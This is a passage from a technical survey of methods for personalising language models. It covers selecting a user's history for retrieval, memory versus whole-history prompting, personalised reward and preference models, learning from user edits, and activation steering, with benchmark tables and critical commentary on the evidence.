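Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, give the example of a user who wants relaxing films for Friday night. The record that shares the most words with the request is about a suspense film the user once wanted on a Friday night, but the relevant record is one about wanting to unwind, which shares few. They add that useful records can interfere with each other. Records about light comedies and films for young children might each help, but together they could lead the model to suggest only children's comedies.

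The PURPLE method learns which records improve the answer. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program is given a situation, picks an action and receives a reward for that action only. The situation is the request and the user's history. The action is an ordered list of five records chosen from 20 that Contriever has found, so there are about 1.86 million possible lists. The reward is the log-probability that a frozen language model assigns to the response the user wrote, given the five records and the request.

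PURPLE gives each record a score that depends on the other records. During training, it draws records one at a time without replacement, with probability proportional to their scores. With three records scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second is 0.6 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.45. PURPLE draws 32 lists this way for each request and adjusts the scores to make lists with above-average rewards more probable. After training, it selects the five records with the highest scores.

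Yuan and colleagues tested PURPLE on LaMP and a related benchmark of longer texts. These are the accuracies on two LaMP tasks with two sizes of Llama 3:

| Selection by | Film tags, 8B | Film tags, 70B | Citations, 8B | Citations, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45.2% | 54.5% | 56.9% | 71.3% |
| Contriever | 47.2% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 71.2% |
| PURPLE | 49.6% | 57.0% | 59.2% | 72.2% |

PURPLE beat Contriever every time, but by at most 2.4 points, while switching to the larger model added between 7 and 14. On citations with the 70-billion-parameter model, asking GPT-5-nano to rank the records worked better than PURPLE, with 73.8% accuracy. Making PURPLE score each record separately instead of jointly lowered its citation accuracy with a smaller model from 66.2% to 61.3%. In a blind test on 250 paraphrased tweets, people preferred PURPLE's version to that of another ranking method 57.2% of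 the time. Giving the model more than five records made the tweets slightly worse, so adding history can do harm even when a trained selector picks it.

PURPLE needs examples of what users wrote, and Yuan and colleagues trained it separately for each task. An assistant could get these examples by logging edited drafts, but not from clicks or silence alone. Training the selection on results predates PURPLE, since *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) used LaMP task scores to train a retriever. By September 2026, *Less Is Personal* (2026), which searches for the smallest set of records sufficient for a good answer, was using a selector like PURPLE as one of eight baselines.

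### Deciding whether to search

Some requests don't need the user's history. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to decide whether each request needs it. The system predicts a user's intent, not their writing style. For example, a reader who highlights a technical term may want a definition, a comparison with related terms or the history of the idea, and their earlier highlights may show which is most likely.

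IntPro can predict a user's intent directly or search the user's past records first. To search, it writes one or more guesses at what the user is trying to do and why, then looks for past records with similar explanations. A larger model wrote those explanations in advance from the known intents. The search therefore compares purposes instead of topics. In a test on dialogue from the MIntRec2.0 dataset, Gemini 3 Flash identified 49.7% of intents without any history. Searching with the full context, including the preceding conversation, gave 49.8%, because most of the records it found had the wrong intent. Searching with a guessed explanation gave 55.6%. But searching with only the current utterance gave 55.1%, so on this dataset most of the gain came from leaving out the surrounding conversation.

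To teach IntPro when to search, the researchers had it attempt each training case eight times. It earns a reward for a correct prediction and a further reward or penalty that depends on whether it searched. Write α for the share of the eight attempts that were correct. The combined reward favours searching when

p(correct with search) − p(correct without) > α − 1/2.

If seven of eight attempts succeed, searching has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 37.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If only one succeeds, the reward favours searching even when it lowers that chance somewhat. This encourages IntPro to search the history in hard cases, though some of those searches may be pointless.

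The researchers compared this policy with two alternatives, in which they forced the same trained model, based on Qwen3-4B, to search always or never. Highlight-Intent contains passages that readers highlighted, and Weibo Post-Sync contains social-media posts.

| | Highlight-Intent | MIntRec2.0 | Weibo Post-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Always search | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
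| IntPro decides | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| Share of cases in which IntPro searched | 12% | 20% | 45% |

Always searching the user's history did worse than never searching it on two of the three datasets. In one case, a reader highlighted a term almost identical to one in their past records, "cyber kill chain". The old record led the model to predict that the reader wanted the term's history, when they wanted a definition. Searching equally often but at random scored 2.5 to 3.4 points lower than letting IntPro choose when to search.

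The gains over the better fixed policy are small, about 12 posts out of 486 on Weibo. They also depend on past records that people had labelled with the correct intent, and ordinary chat logs lack such labels. The "users" in MIntRec2.0 are scripted characters. Still, IntPro shows that a system can learn to ignore a user's history when it isn't needed, and a developer could apply the same idea to preferences about writing.

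*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieved history but separately chooses what to look for in it. Su and colleagues distilled about 66,000 examples into 13 general reasons why an answer suits a person, such as respecting practical constraints or not demanding too much mental effort. For each request, their system drafts an answer with all 13 reasons in the prompt, then removes one at a time and measures how much less probable the same draft becomes. It runs the same test on the model's judgement of which reasons are relevant. It then puts the reasons that matter most on these tests in the final prompt, along with the retrieved records. In October 2026, Su and colleagues reported that this beat plain retrieval on every measure across four benchmarks and four models, though they had built the list of reasons partly from the training data of two of those benchmarks.

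### Short histories may not need retrieval

A retriever is useful only if the reading it saves outweighs the information it misses, and for a new user it may save very little. A user who talks to an assistant for an hour a day produces only about 100,000 tokens in four weeks, a tenth of what some models can read at once (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025, *Convomem Benchmark*). The same paper introduces ConvoMem, a set of 75,336 questions about invented conversations, to compare reading the whole history with using Mem0, a memory system that extracts information from conversations and retrieves it later. The tests used histories of up to 300 conversations.

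| | Whole history in the prompt | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on preferences | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Accuracy on stated facts, shortest histories | 95% | 78% |
| Cost per answer, 300 conversations | about $0.09 | about $0.001 |
| Time per answer, 300 conversations | 23 seconds | 3–7 seconds |

Mem0 did worst when an answer depended on several messages. With 300 conversations, its accuracy on stated facts was 61% when one message contained the answer and 25% when the answer was spread over six. Reading all the conversations gave about 83–84% accuracy in both cases.

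Pakhomov and colleagues conclude that an assistant should read the whole history for the first 30 conversations, can still do so up to about 150, and usually needs retrieval or a mixture of methods after that. These limits are based on cost and delay, since reading everything was still more accurate at 300 conversations, and they will change as prices do. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers put the switch to Mem0 at 50 to 100 conversations. Cost also depends on the model. Reading 300 conversations cost about 7 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 cents with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was nearly as accurate.

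One compromise is to have a model read the history in blocks of ten conversations, note whatever bears on the question, and answer from the notes. Some test questions required the model to apply an unstated consideration, such as a broken ankle when the user asks for weekend plans. On these questions, the compromise scored higher than reading everything at once when one message held the clue (70.8% against 63.5%), but lower when the clue was spread over two (57.7% against 65.5%).

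The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which says that the first 150 conversations don't need RAG. Mem0 was the only retrieval system tested, and it searches extracted memories, so some of its errors may come from the extraction. A plain BM25 or embedding search over the original conversations might have done better. ConvoMem's preferences are also fairly easy to spot. In 98% of the preference questions, the evidence is in a single message, such as a user saying how much they enjoy a particular programming tool. A year of the manager's weekly edits, with 200 words per draft and 60 per final version, is under 14,000 words and would easily fit in a current model's prompt, but an edit contains no such statement, so the model would still have to work out what the edits have in common.

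## How are preference models trained for individual users?

A preference model learns what a user's past choices have in common before the next request arrives. A reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons, but one user supplies a few dozen at best. Most designs therefore train the bulk of the model on data from many people and fit only a small part to each user.

### When users disagree

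Suppose a program rates every response for brevity and formality, each from 0 to 1. Answer A is brief and casual, with features (0.9, 0.2). Answer B is longer and more formal, with features (0.3, 0.8). Write φ(x, y) for the features of response y to request x, and w_u for the weights that user u gives to them. The user's score for a response is then

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Here the manager cares mostly about brevity and her deputy mostly about formality:

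| | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.45 | 0.85 | 65% |
| Deputy | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.75 | 1.35 | 35% |
| Average of the two | (1, 1) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |

The average weights fit neither the manager nor the deputy. If one group is larger, a pooled model favours the majority's preferences. If there are four users like the manager for every one like the deputy, people choose A 59% of the time overall, and an assistant that returns the highest-scoring answer gives A to everyone.

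Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, showed how pooling users' preferences can fail. They simulated two users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest, and kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed. A pooled model based on GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of the choices correctly, and a personalised one 74.8%. No pooled model could have done much better than chance on such data, so the result doesn't show how often averaging matters in practice. In another test, two users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. The pooled model scored 94.9% overall but only 63.3% on the pairs where the users disagreed, which shows that high average accuracy can hide poor predictions where users' preferences differ.

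### Shared features, personal weights

Methods that use the formula above are called reward factorisation. The idea comes from recommender systems, where ratings form a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Most cells are empty, but if tastes differ in only a few ways, a short list of numbers for each user and each item is enough to fill them in. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) apply this to language models. Both replace each item's list with features that a network computes from the response's text, so the model can score responses that nobody has rated. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF.

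Nobody tells the network to measure brevity or formality. Training adjusts the features and all the users' weights together until they make the recorded choices probable. LoRe starts from the 4,096-number embeddings of an existing reward model and learns a single linear map from them to a handful of features. For a new user, it freezes the map and finds the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−w · [φ(x, y₊) − φ(x, y₋)])),

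where y₊ is the response the user chose and y₋ the one they rejected.

The features of A and B differ by (0.6, −0.6), so a choice between them depends only on the gap between the user's two weights. If the user picks the briefer answer in seven of ten such pairs, the best-fitting gap is 1.41. If she picks it in all ten, the best-fitting gap is infinite, which would make the model certain after only ten choices. PReF prevents this by penalising large weights. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it can't give formality a negative weight for someone who dislikes it and needs a separate feature for informality.

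The sum of the user's weights can't be inferred from these pairs, however many she judges. Someone with weights (2.5, 1.5) would choose between A and B exactly as the manager does. To fill gaps like this, PReF next asks about the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the weights that still fit the user's answers. After several questions comparing brief, casual responses with long, formal ones, it would compare a brief, formal response with a long, casual one. In a test with simulated judgements, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

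The learned features need not match traits a person would recognise, because different sets of features can give the same predictions. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does mixing the features together if the weights are adjusted to match. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label PReF's features by reading the responses that scored highest and lowest on each. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the traits they had given their simulated users.

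Twenty-eight volunteers also tested PReF, each choosing between two answers to 30 prompts. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to their first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's usual one and the other was adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the features came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers gave explicit feedback, and preference pairs inferred from behaviour would contain more errors.

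### Ideal points

A positive weight on brevity means that shorter is always better, which is rarely what people want. *PAL* (2024) represents a user by an ideal point and predicts that they will prefer whichever response lies closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of prototypes, which training learns from all users:

a_u = Σ w_{u,k} · p_k.

Here p_k is the k-th prototype, and the user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0), for pure brevity, and (0, 1), for pure formality, and the manager's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Her ideal point is (0.8, 0.2). Its squared distance is 0.01 from A and 0.61 from B, so she should prefer A. An even briefer answer at (1.0, 0.2) is 0.04 away and loses to A, whereas the factorised model with weights (1.5, 0.5) would rank it above A. (PAL actually measures distance after passing the points through a learned network,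 which this example leaves out.)

A factorised model can also represent "short but not terse", but only if training produces a feature that is highest for responses of moderate length. In PAL, every ideal point lies between the prototypes, so the model can't fit a user whose tastes are more extreme than any prototype. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the request and scores each response by multiplication instead of distance. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

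### Reading a new user's choices

LoRe, PReF and PAL have to solve a small optimisation problem for every new user. Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains a network called an encoder to go directly from a few choices to a user embedding. The encoder combines the choices into a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean and a variance, over possible embeddings. The program draws one embedding z from this distribution, and a second network uses it to score responses. Training minimises

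−log σ(r(y₊, z) − r(y₋, z)) + KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the usual penalty for poor predictions. The second measures how far this user's distribution q is from a shared distribution p. This term keeps the embeddings in one region, so a new user's embedding is likely to fall where the scoring network has been trained.

The second term can also push the encoder to ignore differences between users, because it falls to zero if everyone gets the same distribution. VPL then becomes a pooled model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents this collapse and offers a way to detect it. For each user, the researchers create a fictional user who made the opposite choice every time. A working encoder gives the fictional user a mirrored mean and the same variance, while a collapsed encoder returns nearly the same distribution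 for both users. The method also uses the mirror pattern to guide training.

VPL's language tests were also easier than learning from a real person's history. The encoder read between two and eight choices from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues liken the pool to a survey that each user partly fills in. Training can teach an encoder what each answer to a fixed survey implies, but the manager's edits produce new pairs every week. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's accuracy barely improved when new users supplied more choices, while LoRe's rose steadily. The ranking of these methods varies between papers, however.

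*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict some of a group's preferences from others given as context. It doesn't use a separate user embedding. Training covers many groups and randomly splits each group's preferences into context and targets, so the transformer learns to generalise from a few examples. It can then predict a new group's preferences from some examples, without changing any parameters.

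Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, report that reward models given a user's past choices as context fail to pick up which response in each pair was preferred. Their method, P-TTT, instead adjusts a set of "fast weights" for each user while the system is in use, with an objective based directly on which response the user preferred.

### Allowing for uncertainty

LoRe can assign a user the same weights after three choices as after three hundred, and the weights don't show which estimate is more reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, from April 2026, addresses this by combining VPL's encoder with factorised rewards. The method, VRF, uses each past choice to make a separate estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, and gives each estimate a variance. It then combines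 the estimates, giving more influence to those with lower variance. For example, if one choice gives an estimate of 1.0 with variance 0.5 and another gives 0 with variance 2, the combined estimate is 0.8 with variance 0.4.

VRF represents each shared feature as a distribution in the same space as the user's. It gives more weight to features whose distributions are close to the user's in both position and spread, so a vague estimate of the user leads to different weights from a precise one with the same centre. Once a language model has processed a new user's choices, computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF.

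VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the features disagree about a pair. The probability becomes

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where m is the usual gap between the two scores and s² is the weighted variance of the features' individual gaps. To apply this to the manager, her weights have to add up to 1, so halve them to (0.75, 0.25) and double the features. Then m is still 0.6, s² is 1.08, and the chance that she prefers A falls from 65% to 62%. But s² would be just as large if the system had thousands of her choices and knew for certain that she valued both features. This part of the method treats mixed tastes as if they were uncertain ones.

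The predicted probabilities were usually better calibrated than those of a pooled model. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On a dataset of Reddit summaries with 150 training pairs per user, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points. The comparison doesn't include another personalised method, so some of the improvement may come from personalisation rather than the treatment of uncertainty.

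### From scores to answers

Using a personal score to choose among several candidate answers takes a lot of computation if a large reward model has to process each one. For LoRe, Bose and colleagues suggest an alternative, which is to train one language model for each shared feature and blend the models according to the user's weights.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that selecting the best candidate response is a bigger problem than generating good candidates. When a program selected candidates by comparing them with what the user had actually written, the match kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but it soon stopped improving when general-purpose reward models made the selection. The researchers therefore trained a ranking network with 1 to 30 million parameters. It reuses the numbers the language model has already computed for the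 request, the user's profile and each candidate, so it doesn't have to process the text again. Across nine datasets, it chose better than four reward models with seven or eight billion parameters.

The ranker learns to predict how many words, in the same order, a candidate will share with the user's own text, so it needs no preference pairs from the user. The manager's final versions could serve as that text. However, shared wording is a crude measure of preference, because she might be just as happy with four bullet points in different words.

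### Training on invented people

Learning shared features requires data from many users who have each made several choices, and such data are rare. PRISM had fewer than four training comparisons per user after Bose and colleagues split it for training and testing. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) instead generated more than a million preferences from simulated users. Their datasets include ELIX, Review and Roleplay, on which POPI was later tested.

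Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) treats each user as a separate small learning problem, as group preference optimisation does with groups. The earlier method predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas FSPO trains the language model that writes the responses. In each training step, the model receives a few of one user's choices in its prompt, and the program tests it on another choice by the same user. The loss is

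(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, training aims for a gap of 5 and stops pushing once it gets there. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in view.

Singh and colleagues found that the invented data had to be both varied and consistent. To get varied answers, they had a model list several viewpoints before writing. For a question about learning to cook, these might include watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. Listing viewpoints and using several models lowered the average similarity between answers from 0.94 to 0.71.

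Consistency was harder because a short persona doesn't specify most preferences. A simulated user might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a persona didn't determine a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice in future. The entropy of the labels was 0.64 before this step and 0.13 afterwards, where 0.69 is completely random.

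They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on these data. In the Roleplay test, an LLM judge that knew each simulated user's persona compared the resulting answers with the original model's:

| Method | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Training with the same kind of loss, no personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written user description | 90.3% |
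| True persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, evenly divided by gender and continent, for a test with 11 questions. The participants first chose between pairs of answers, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. They preferred its new answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied viewpoints 72% of the time. Real people preferred FSPO's answers less often than simulated users did, but the training on simulated users did carry over to real people.

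It is unclear how much of that success came from personalisation. A model trained without personalisation won 72.4% of comparisons with simulated users, so more than half of FSPO's gain over an even split came from generally better answers. The human study could have separated the two effects by including that model, or by showing participants answers based on someone else's choices, but it did neither.

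### Three ways to learn from an edit

FSPO and the factorised models learn from pairs, but an edit contains more information than a pair. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use an edit, such as the manager cutting a 200-word paragraph to a 60-word list.

- As a demonstration, the list is an example of what the assistant should have written, and training makes it more probable.
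- As a preference, the list beats the paragraph, and training widens the gap between them.
- As a cost, the amount of editing measures how bad the paragraph was. A model learns to predict this amount, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to keep it low.

User edits work best as demonstrations when they turn the draft into the user's ideal version. Misra and colleagues prove that if an edit does this with probability at least γ, the edited texts, taken together, are at most (1 − γ) times as far from the ideal as the drafts were. An assistant that imitates the edits perfectly may therefore keep up to 20% of its original error if γ is 0.8, and up to 80% if γ is 0.2.

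Learning from preferences works even when users leave edits half-finished, because a partial edit still shows which direction is better. The recorded pairs must cover the kinds of response that matter. The proof also assumes that users' edits match the proportions in which an ideal assistant would write each response. For example, if an ideal assistant would write a list four times as often as a paragraph, the user must be four times as likely to turn a paragraph into a list as the reverse. Learning from how much users edit works well when that amount is easy to predict and the original assistant already produces some good responses.

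The experiments used the summary and email tasks from CIPHER, with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant. A "strong" user edited drafts to fit all of their preferences at once, and a "weak" user edited them to fit a random selection of those preferences. Training used edits from one type of user, but testing always used the strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing as a proportion of the draft's length, so lower is better.

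| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations from the weak user were nearly useless for summaries. Preferences from the weak user's edits worked better, but those from the strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training did. The models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to cut off the repetition before measuring the edits.

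The last row uses cost in a different way. The system keeps the three trained models and, before each draft, picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α√(log t / N),

where t is the number of drafts so far and N is how often it has used that model. The subtracted term favours models it has rarely tried. This approach and the combined loss were practically level on the paper's measure of worst-case performance (0.159 and 0.161). Misra and colleagues didn't train an assistant on cost with reinforcement learning, because their version of that method is impractical to compute.

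The training sets had 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. At one edit a week, the manager would need almost 400 years to produce the larger set. Fine-tuning on edits therefore suits a team or company with shared preferences better than one person, unless combined with a method that needs less data from each user.

### Storing the effect of feedback

*UPSHIFT*, released in November 2026, needs neither preference pairs nor training. It works on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) reason that when a user asks for a change, the activations for the next reply should shift in the direction the user wants. Part of this shift is specific to the topic or task, but the part that recurs across many conversations may reflect a lasting preference.

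For each of a user's past conversations, UPSHIFT subtracts the model's average activations during the first reply from its average activations during a reply after feedback. It then averages these differences across the conversations. For example, in a model with only two activations, feedback in three conversations might change them by (0.6, −0.3), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.1). The average is (0.5, 0), because the first activation rose every time and the changes in the second cancel out. When the user makes a new request, UPSHIFT multiplies the average by a small constant and adds the result to the activations at one layer of the frozen model while the model writes its reply.

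The researchers created 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, which describe people's careers but not what kind of answers they prefer. Each simulated user held 60 four-round conversations with Qwen3-8B and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted with the same profile, then judged answers on ten new topics without being told which were steered. The researchers converted its judgments into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

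| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without steering | 1364 | 1342 |
| Rating with the best setting of UPSHIFT | 1605 | 1592 |
| Advantage of the user's own direction over other users' | 32–72 | 37–105 |
| Largest advantage of adding the direction over subtracting it | about 240 | about 282 |

The gains of 241 and 250 points correspond to winning about 80% of comparisons. The best setting used the last reply in each conversation, which came after all the feedback. Every other setting also beat the unsteered model.

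Only a minority of the gain seems to come from each user's own direction, although Wang and colleagues conclude from the two controls that this direction explains the gains. A user's own direction beat other users' directions by at most 72 points on the smaller model, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons, so another user's direction probably produced most of the improvement. Feedback may push replies towards things that nearly everyone wants, such as more specific answers. The second control, which subtracts the direction, would remove those shared improvements too, so it can't separate them from personal preferences. The test of other users' directions also covered only five of the 40 users.

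UPSHIFT stores very little and adds nothing to the prompt, but it requires access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models don't usually give. A direction computed for one model may not work after an update. The same direction is applied to every request, so it can't reflect preferences that vary with the task.

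## Which approach predicts users best?

POPI, LoRe, FSPO and UPSHIFT each outperformed the methods they were compared with in the papers that introduced them, but those papers used different users, models and measures. A few studies have tested several approaches on the same people. No approach performed best in all of them, and training a model on many other people's choices often helps more than any information about the user.

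### Choices on two chat platforms

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe and competing methods on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they assembled from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. Each method uses a user's earlier choices to predict later ones, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy with 95% intervals for each method, all using Llama 3.3 70B as the base model.

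| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| Judge, user's demographics | – | 53.9% ± 1.2 |
| Judge, persona | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| Judge, selected examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Group preference optimisation | 58.1% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 1.2 |
| Trained reward model, unpersonalised | 71.5% ± 5.1 | 63.5% ± 1.7 |
| The same reward model with personas | 72.2% ± 5.3 | 64.0% ± 1.7 |

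VPL and PAL needed too much memory at this size. With smaller Llama models, they scored between 55% and 61% on Chatbot Arena and between 54% and 58% on PRISM.

The unpersonalised reward model won easily, although it would make the same prediction for the manager and her deputy. Its advantage was its training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on about 23,000 comparisons for Chatbot Arena and 43,500 for PRISM, including pairs they had filtered out of the benchmark, so it learned what people on each platform tend to like. The judges had no such training. Group preference optimisation needs several choices from each user as context, so it could train only on the benchmark's own training users, and Chatbot Arena had just 23 of them. Because the comparison holds the language model and the test users fixed but not the amount of training data, it can't show that personalised reward models are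 worse in principle.

The Chatbot Arena intervals are wide because the test covers only 89 people. The reward model's 71.5% is 203 correct predictions out of 284, and adding personas gave two more correct predictions. The judges' percentages fit 568 judgements, presumably because each judge saw every pair in both orders. Two judgements of the same pair aren't independent, so the judges' intervals should probably be even wider. The intervals for the judge with and without examples overlap on Chatbot Arena but not on PRISM, which has far more test pairs and is the better evidence that examples help.

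The filtering also made the benchmark harder for the judges. Ryan and colleagues removed every pair on which five language models agreed, since such pairs were either too obvious or probably mistakes by the user. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five, while the trained reward model had no part in the filtering. The benchmark therefore leaves out the easy pairs that all five models got right, so Llama's 56.7% is lower than it would be on ordinary traffic.

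SynthesizeMe raised accuracy in 12 of 14 further tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini judges. The exceptions were the two strongest judges on Chatbot Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.3% to 66.7%. Both gained on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on Chatbot Arena's published data, in which case they would already reflect its users' preferences. The scores fit this explanation, since without user information Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3-32B by six points on Chatbot Arena but by only 0.3 on PRISM. However, each Gemini score comes from a single run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop amounts to ten judgements out of 568.

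SynthesizeMe did help another strong judge, OpenAI's o3. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *P-GenRM* that it raised o3's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 64.5% to 67.7%. The standard errors are nearly two points, so this isn't conclusive either, but it is some evidence that a capable judge can learn from a user's history.

### Does the right person's history matter?

Zhang and colleagues repeated most of the PersonalRewardBench tests with Llama 3.1 and added two methods. In one, a judge reads the user's past choices, writes a persona and a weighted list of criteria for the current request, and scores each answer against them. The other, P-GenRM, is a reward model trained to do the same. It first learns to imitate evaluations written by o3, then trains with reinforcement learning on the users' recorded choices.

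| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no user information | 56.4% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Judge, raw past choices | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Judge, SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 63.1% | 54.7% | 58.2% |
| Judge, persona and criteria | 62.2% | 65.6% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained reward model, unpersonalised | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
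| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

P-GenRM beat the unpersonalised reward model by 2 to 5.5 points. Some of that gain may come from o3's evaluations and from reasoning in words before scoring, neither of which the unpersonalised model had.

Another of their tests separates the user's history from these general advantages. P-GenRM can evaluate a pair several times and average the scores, using either the user's own history or the histories of the most similar other users. With eight evaluations, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM using the user's own history, compared with 66.9% and 57.7% using similar users' histories. P-GenRM therefore clearly uses the individual's choices. The gap of seven or eight points still overstates what a history adds, because a model trained to rely on the user's history will make mistakes with the wrong history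 that it might not make with none.

The highest scores, 75.9% and 68.1%, came from averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's history with eight based on similar users. Averaging 32 evaluations based on the user's history alone did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%. Both methods require the model to write dozens of evaluations for one comparison, which may be acceptable when training an assistant but is a lot of computation during a conversation.

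Zhang and colleagues also compared inferred preferences with stated ones. On a 15% sample of PRISM, o3 scored 62.4% without user information, 64.0% when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2% when given the user's instructions for how the AI should behave. It scored 66.2% with a persona, the user's instructions and the user's ratings of what matters to them. If these small differences replicate, a person's history and their stated wishes contain partly different information, and a system should use both.

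### A summary against the original examples

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, compared personas with retrieval more directly. For each of two LaMP tasks, choosing a news article's category and predicting a product rating, they gave the same frozen model different text about the same 200 people. Their method, PersonaLink, writes a persona of about 250 tokens with a summary, a few examples and some decision rules. It then tests the persona on some of the user's other labelled items and rewrites it to fix the errors. Retrieval used BM25. In the table, the rating error is the average distance from the true rating in stars.

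| Text in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | News: accuracy | Ratings: average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0 | 0.645 | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | same budget as the persona | 0.665 | 0.565 |
| PersonaLink's persona | 250 | 0.745 | 0.455 |
| One retrieved item | 100 | 0.695 | 0.415 |
| Three retrieved items | 300 | 0.760 | 0.290 |
| Five retrieved items | 500 | 0.765 | 0.285 |
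| Twenty retrieved items | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.250 |
| The user's whole profile | 18,800 | 0.715 | 0.280 |

The second row, which uses another person's profile, tests whether any extra text would help. Such a profile still shows the model what the task looks like and which labels people use, so if it had worked as well as the right profile, the gain would not have come from information about the individual. It helped slightly with news but made rating predictions worse than no information, presumably because the model copied how generously or strictly the other person rates.

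On news, PersonaLink was two points behind five retrieved items, and the difference was not significant. This doesn't establish that the two match, because with one test article for each of 200 people, the experiment could easily miss a real gap of several points. PersonaLink scored 0.755 before any rewriting, so the rewriting didn't help. On ratings, the persona reduced the error by only 0.045 stars, while five retrieved reviews reduced it by 0.215.

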